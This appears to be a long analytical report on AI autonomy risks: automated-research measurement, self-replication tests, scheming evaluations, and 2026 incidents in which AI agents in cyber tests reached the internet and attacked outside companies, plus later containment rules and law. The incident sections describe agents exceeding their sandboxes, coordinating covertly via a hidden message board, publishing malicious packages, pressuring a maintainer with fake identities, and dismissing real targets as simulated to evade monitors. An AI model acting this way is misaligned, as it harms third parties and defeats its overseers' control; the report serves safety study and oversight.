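Some extreme risks need no outside attacker. A model that does much of the work of AI research could speed up development until dangerous abilities arrive faster than staff can test for them or build safeguards. A model could also act against its operators, or copy itself to computers they can't reach. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a third-party summary, Anthropic assesses automated research and loss of control separately, and counts a model's harmful actions whether they are deliberate or inadvertent. But the two risks are connected, because a company that lets models run its experiments also gives them access to its code and computing power.

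### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of progress towards automated research is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow attempt has less effect than it would on an ordinary average. METR then runs the model six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

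p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The same curve gives the horizon at other levels of reliability; if b is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models usually finish much faster, so it doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and always failed another third.

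Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. METR needed new tasks to measure this because its old set was unreliable above 16 hours. METR (2026) had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the old set.

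The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

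Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for a model, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-fitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

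METR's tasks are also cleaner than real work because they are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. The people METR times are closer to new hires than to staff who know a project well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios partly reflect errors in the extrapolation, so they don't measure how far off METR's own results are, but they still make it hard to argue that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do three days of a researcher's work.

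### Research judgement

Much of research is deciding what is worth doing, which a program can't easily check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

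*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among people and 50% for guessing.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), another test of research judgement, had a very different result. It gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so a model's coding skill mattered less. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

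The two results are compatible. TasteVal tests how well a model chooses experiments once someone has set the problem, and the experiments' results show whether it chose well. TASTE tests whether a model can pick the problems and approaches that experts find promising, and the experts may be wrong. Opus 5.5 is also newer than Fable 5. A company could therefore automate a large part of its research while people still chose the direction, and that might be enough to speed up progress considerably.

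### Has progress doubled its pace?

AI would cross Anthropic's automated-research threshold if it doubled the pace of progress. To check for this, Anthropic uses AECI, its version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The test divides the slope of the recent trend by the slope of an earlier one. If models used to gain one point a month and now gain two, the ratio is 2.

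The estimates rose quickly in the autumn of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5, about 1.7 times in a later card, and about 1.9 times when the calculation includes recent internal models. The last increase shows how much the estimate depends on which models the company counts.

The index can also miss improvements that matter to researchers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes an internal model that Anthropic called a noticeable improvement over Mythos 5 for internal use. It scored only 1.5 points higher on AECI, which is about a month's progress. Mowshowitz suspects that the score understates the improvement. By design, the test also detects a faster trend only after the company has trained the better models.

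A steeper slope doesn't show that AI caused the speedup, since progress might also accelerate because a company bought more computing power or hired more people. METR examined this with access to Anthropic's internal data, and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the speedup due to AI at 1.7 times, which is about 2 to the power 0.8.

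On that figure, Anthropic is just short of its threshold. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the same evidence and thought the company had already crossed it. The baseline may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with 2018–2024, and if progress was already faster in 2024 and 2025, METR's estimate understates the acceleration as Anthropic defines it. The range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but the evidence is strong enough that the company should have to explain why it thinks it has not.

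### Why developers ask their staff

Developers turned to internal evidence partly because models had become too capable for the tests to measure. Before Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. It was weaker in open-ended work, where it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

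For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic, the company that wanted to release the model: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

Asking staff how much a model helps them is quick, but their answers are hard to interpret. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also poor at estimating how much AI speeds them up. METR also found that the report had overlooked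 the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it.

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The difference is large, but it comes from one task with an easily measured result. It also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, or how much faster the company as a whole would make progress.

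Companies hold the fullest evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw data on training runs, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. The assessment is much better than a company's summary of its own survey, but outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, and METR itself thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

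### Could a model copy itself?

The main public test of self-replication is UK AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025). It divides the problem into four parts: obtaining money and other resources, copying model weights out of a protected system, installing them on new computers, and continuing to run there. It doesn't include an attempt at a complete escape. The original version had 86 tasks in 20 groups.

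Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. In its later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI put the best models' success rate on self-replication tests at about 60%, compared with about 5% in 2023.

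Scores on separate parts are hard to convert into a chance of escape. A model that passes each of four stages 80% of the time would complete all four in about 41% of attempts, if failures at different stages were unrelated. But a stage it can never pass would stop every attempt unless a person helped. Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. The test also means something different for open-weight models, because anyone can already copy their weights. The remaining obstacles are finding money and computers and avoiding shutdown.

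RepliBench tests whether a model can replicate itself when instructed to, not whether it would choose to. AISI had not seen a model try to copy itself unprompted. Loss of control would require a model to have the skill, the inclination to use it, and the opportunity.

### Tests of deception and unauthorised action

A test of tendency gives the model an ordinary task and a chance to misbehave, without instructing it to misbehave. OpenAI used this design when it gave Astra and Sol impossible tasks that tempted them to attack the surrounding security systems. Other tests give a model a reason to hide something from its user, such as a rule that conflicts with its goal, and then check its report for lies or omissions.

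In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research used 26 tests to measure "covert actions", in which a model secretly breaks rules or underperforms on purpose. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases. After the model was trained to learn rules against deception and reason about them, the rate fell to 0.4%. Some of the improvement may have come from evaluation awareness, because models were less likely to act covertly when they thought they were in a test.

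Anthropic also uses an automated assessment that covers a wider range of behaviour, including deception and cooperation with users' misuse. It found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests for deception and self-replication. An average over many scenarios is useful for comparing models on the same tests, but it is a poor estimate of how often a model will misbehave in real work, because the testers chose the scenarios. A low average can also hide a rare but serious failure. A more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves, so the same rate of misbehaviour is more dangerous in a stronger model.

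### How the companies classified their models

Anthropic decided in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated research and was not close to replacing its research staff. Anthropic says it reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, but raised its rating of alignment risk (the risk of harmful actions by the model itself) from "very low" to "low" after a series of incidents. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. That doesn't show how much the model accelerates research, since a model can double the pace of research without being able to do all of it. Mowshowitz criticized the automated-research part of Mythos 5.2's system card under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

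OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets the High threshold for AI self-improvement at the equivalent of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It lists self-replication and sandbagging as areas for further research, without thresholds. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattack, but the rating also led to controls on the model's own actions inside the company.

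Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. Google may have gained less from AI than Anthropic, or the two companies may be measuring different things, and outsiders can't tell which without a shared measure.

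### Risk before release

The risk from automated research arises when a company uses a model internally, so a test just before public release comes too late. A misaligned model may also have its best opportunities to cause harm inside the company, where it can work on training code, monitoring systems and its own successors. Mowshowitz reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it intended only for internal use. A rule that required tests only before public release would not cover that model. Models that are released can also exist long before their launch. METR had recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model launched.

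Developers can reasonably object that they learn what a model can do by using it, and that full testing of every checkpoint would slow their work a lot. But they can introduce internal access gradually, starting with a few staff, a sandbox and close monitoring, and giving the model wider permissions as evidence accumulates. Outsiders can also assess a whole company at intervals instead of one model at a time, as METR did at Anthropic. This covers models the company never releases, but METR's assessment took months and depended on Anthropic's consent.

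## Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, cyber tests caused harm when models broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. A realistic test gives a capable agent a target, tools to attack it and many hours to keep trying, usually with the developer's cyber safeguards switched off. Some tests also allow internet access, because a real attacker would have it. Axios reports that when EquiStamp's chief executive told one frontier developer that unpublished flaws for a harder test would be expensive, the developer replied that its model could search for new ones on the open internet.

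Such tests also favour behaviour that makes a model hard to contain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that they select for persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. With so many runs, even very rare misbehaviour is likely to appear.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The first incident to become public happened in July, while OpenAI was running the exploit test ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access and had no permitted way to communicate. But they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach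 the internet.

The agents used this service as a message board and as a route to the internet. One agent left the first note on 12 May, during training, and another reached the internet on 26 May. By 4 July, heavy activity by the agents had caused an outage. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had restored the message board and their internet access.

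Over the following days, the agents searched other companies' systems for ExploitGym solutions. One agent took control of a sandbox in a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Agents then ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

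OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. The company already used automated monitors to read models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

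Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the flag, but had read online that they also needed to use the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not improve their scores. Some agents declined to take part and called it unethical. One agent had doubts about attacking a real company, but continued after another agent posted "GO".

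### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that began on 23 July and found three incidents within a day. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth, which the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

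All four happened in capture-the-flag tests that Irregular built. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of anything to get online.

| Model | What it did | Who was affected | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Broke into real systems after it could not abort its task | Third parties | Not yet studied in depth |
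| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | The company, whose credentials and user data the model took and some of whose records it deleted | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for Python software | 15 systems that installed the package, and a security company whose database the model entered | Decided that it was in a simulation and continued |
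| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one | One company | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

When Anthropic published its first report, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 reviewed. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts, which could easily miss something so rare.

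Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### UK AISI's open connection

The British incident took place between 25 and 28 July, while UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters.

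In 10 of the runs, UK AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

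AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. A mistake in some prompts had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond the task.

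AISI's 21 July report of cheating in all of its cyber capability tests had been some warning. AISI later admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable.

### The report about Kimi K3

Days after AISI's disclosure, a US security firm, Frontier Security, said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped an AISI sandbox. According to *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, the model did not try to breach other companies' websites. Moonshot and AISI did not immediately comment.

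The evidence for a Chinese counterpart to the American incidents is weak because the story does not say whether Frontier Security had instructed the model to escape. Some tests, such as AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, measure whether agents can break out of sandboxes. An escape in such a test would show only ability, while an escape during an unrelated task would also show that the model exceeds its instructions.

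Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, was more concerned that the public version of Kimi K3 lacked guardrails. AISI and the American developers had run their models with safeguards reduced or switched off, but the public could not use those versions. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and connect it to the internet.

### Why the models carried on

The incidents had different immediate causes. Irregular's tests were misconfigured, and checking the connection would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic. AISI had granted internet access on purpose, and a stricter default would have prevented what happened there. OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier using previously unknown flaws, so OpenAI needed a stronger sandbox. But none of these causes explains why models attacked outsiders once they could reach them.

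In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about the internet and seemed to believe that real systems were part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September, admitting that it had relied too heavily on the model's own statements about its beliefs.

The new account rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were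 real.

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless about harm. This conclusion is well supported for Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew the company was real but assumed that the test authorised the attack. When researchers added clues that the test did not authorise it, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model stopped by itself, but it continued in most reruns, so stopping may have been luck.

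*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but other developers' models produced similar results.

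In these findings, the belief or claim that everything was a test served as a reason to behave worse, whereas the usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Testers who dismiss an attack because the model called its surroundings simulated could therefore miss a real danger. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model mentions a simulation.

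Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed the problem because they had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. In a later replication of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure is a poor estimate of how often they would take such actions on the real internet.

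On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. When OpenAI released Astra earlier that month, part of its justification was that the model broke security restrictions less often than Sol. Both findings can be true, because a model can misbehave less overall but more in one situation. Still, AISI's result weakens OpenAI's justification in situations where the possible damage is large.

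### Containing the tests

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and began building more isolated sandboxes. For models at least as capable as Sol, it now requires automated monitoring of their reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools. It is also training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken, which addresses one of the pressures behind the incident.

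Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. By 31 August both had resumed under new rules, which apply to any organisation testing an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards. Tests run without internet access by default. Before starting, testers must check that the task has a solution and have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision. Prompts must state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment that may be false. A live monitor must alert a person and end any run that goes out of bounds.

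AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it had promised to make before resuming them. The first was tighter control of internet access, which AISI had said staff would have to justify each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer AISI's standard practice. The second was monitoring during a run. AISI had previously relied on general security monitoring, which detected the traffic afterwards. The third was a review of test design. AISI had promised extra checks that the intended route works, and limits set on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task.

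These changes make tests less realistic. A model without internet access may fail at an attack that a criminal using the same model could complete, so testers may underestimate the danger. They can put the necessary tools inside the range or allow only certain connections, but they have to guess in advance what the model will need. When a monitor stops a run, testers can't measure what the model would have done next. If the prompt sets explicit limits, the test no longer shows whether the model would have respected them without a reminder. These drawbacks are reasonable for tests of cyber ability, since the alternative puts people at risk who never agreed to take part.

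AISI described its changes as a first phase and had resumed most, but not all, of its evaluations. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors reviewing transcripts afterwards, however, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, doubts that tighter sandboxes and monitoring can fully solve the problem, because it is hard for people to build a secure sandbox for something much smarter than they are.

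Anthropic can impose its rules on outside testers because they need its permission to use an unreleased model. Moonshot has no such control over people who download and test Kimi K3, so those testers choose their own precautions.

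## What the law requires before release

China requires companies to get approval before they offer a generative AI service to the public, but the required tests mostly concern the content of the service's answers. The European Union and California require the largest developers to assess and report on catastrophic risks, and New York and Illinois soon will, but none of these governments requires developers to get permission to release a model. This contrast still held in late 2026, although export rules had begun to make it less clear-cut on both sides.

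| Law | What it covers | What the developer must test | Who sees the results | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Systemic risks, using state-of-the-art methods | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ training operations | Catastrophic risks, using the developer's own methods | The public and a state agency, in summary | $1 million per violation |
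| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | The public, in summary | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (main duties from January 2028) | Much as in California | Much as in California | The public in summary, and an auditor | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China, Interim Measures (2023) | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Mainly training data and answers | The internet regulator, before launch | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

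### The European Union

The EU and the American states use computing power as a rough stand-in for danger. A common way to estimate a model's training computation is to multiply six by the number of parameters active at once and by the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, its main model at the end of 2024:

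6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, though the model was close to the frontier at the time. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as having systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or number of users. Developers who publish a model's weights are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from the duties for models with systemic risk, so a Chinese company that offers a large enough open-weight model in Europe has the same duties as OpenAI.

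A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished. It must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

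The Act doesn't specify which tests to run, but a voluntary Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must have, before release, a safety framework that sets out what triggers an evaluation and who is responsible for it. They must also decide whether the risks are acceptable before proceeding with development or deployment. They report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

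By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer had signed. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but has to show that it complies in some other way.

Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, much as they do in their voluntary frameworks. The important difference is that the AI Office can question those criteria, demand documents and run its own evaluations, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But a developer does not have to wait for the office's verdict before releasing a model, and if the model is open-weight, a withdrawal order could not recover copies already downloaded.

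### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It succeeded SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The California State Assembly's analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower" and "very light-touch", with transparency as the main means of keeping developers accountable.

Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far below the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. The model must also have given expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control.

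Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, they may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model. Large developers' reports also summarise the results of their risk assessments and any third-party evaluations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

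SB 53 also applies to models that a company never releases. Large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that address risk from internal use, though a quarterly summary can easily arrive after a model has been in use for weeks.

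These rules set no minimum standard for the tests. The framework has to describe how the developer assesses dangerous abilities, but the developer chooses the methods and thresholds, and the law requires only the tests that the framework promises. The thresholds for coverage leave another gap. In *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers noted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

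New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The version she signed in March 2026 follows California's approach instead and omits the prohibition, which was the closest any of these state laws came to barring a dangerous release. It also lowers the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

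The amended act is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the state could add detail about testing without passing a new law. IRMI notes that the act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so having its headquarters abroad would not exempt a developer.

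*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. That is true of how companies publish their frameworks and reports, but the country still has no common test, since two companies can comply with the same law while using different thresholds and evidence. No federal statute requires these tests, and the federal government has relied on voluntary agreements with the companies.

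### Did OpenAI break its own rules?

The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also rated it High in biology, but not in AI self-improvement.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards were meant to stop a model with High cyber ability from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Fortune, 2026). If the allegation is true, OpenAI broke the law by failing to follow its published framework, even if the model did no harm.

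OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, lacked such autonomy. But the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the report it published with the model.

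OpenAI may well have intended this reading from the start, but it published the clarification together with the model that benefited from it, so outsiders had reason to give it less weight than a rule written beforehand. The dispute also exposes a weakness in laws that hold companies to their own promises. Prosecutors can enforce precise commitments more easily than vague ones, so developers may respond by making their frameworks less specific.

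Only California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the law's heavier duties, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The EU could fine a company of that size up to €15 million.

Illinois has tried to make such disputes easier to settle. It is the first state to require an independent auditor to check large developers' compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor could examine which safeguards a company had put in place, which the Midas Project could not do. But auditors check each company against the standards it sets for itself (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). They could find that a company had skipped a promised test, but the law doesn't require them to judge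 whether the test was good enough. An annual audit can also come many months after a release, and the audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028.

More general state laws can also apply to careless testing of an unreleased model, but usually only after something has gone wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 that it "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection law (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). They listed warning signs that had preceded the intrusion, including earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected.

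### China's approval before launch

The main Chinese rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. It applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every public chatbot.

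The company first assesses its model or hires someone to do so. It submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and an account officials can use to try the service. The provincial office reviews and tests the service, then passes the file to the national regulator. If the national regulator accepts the file, the service appears on a public list and can launch. A company that builds its product on another company's registered model goes through a simpler local procedure.

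China formally calls this process filing, not licensing, but a company that must wait for the regulator's acceptance before launching is in much the same position as one applying for a licence. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) calls the process a "release gate". The United States and the EU have no equivalent for general-purpose models.

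The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets out what the assessment should cover. It is officially only recommended, but regulators use it to review applications, so companies can't safely ignore it. Reviewers check at least 4,000 random items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. To test the model's answers, the company builds three banks of questions and uses a random sample from each.

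| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all the listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

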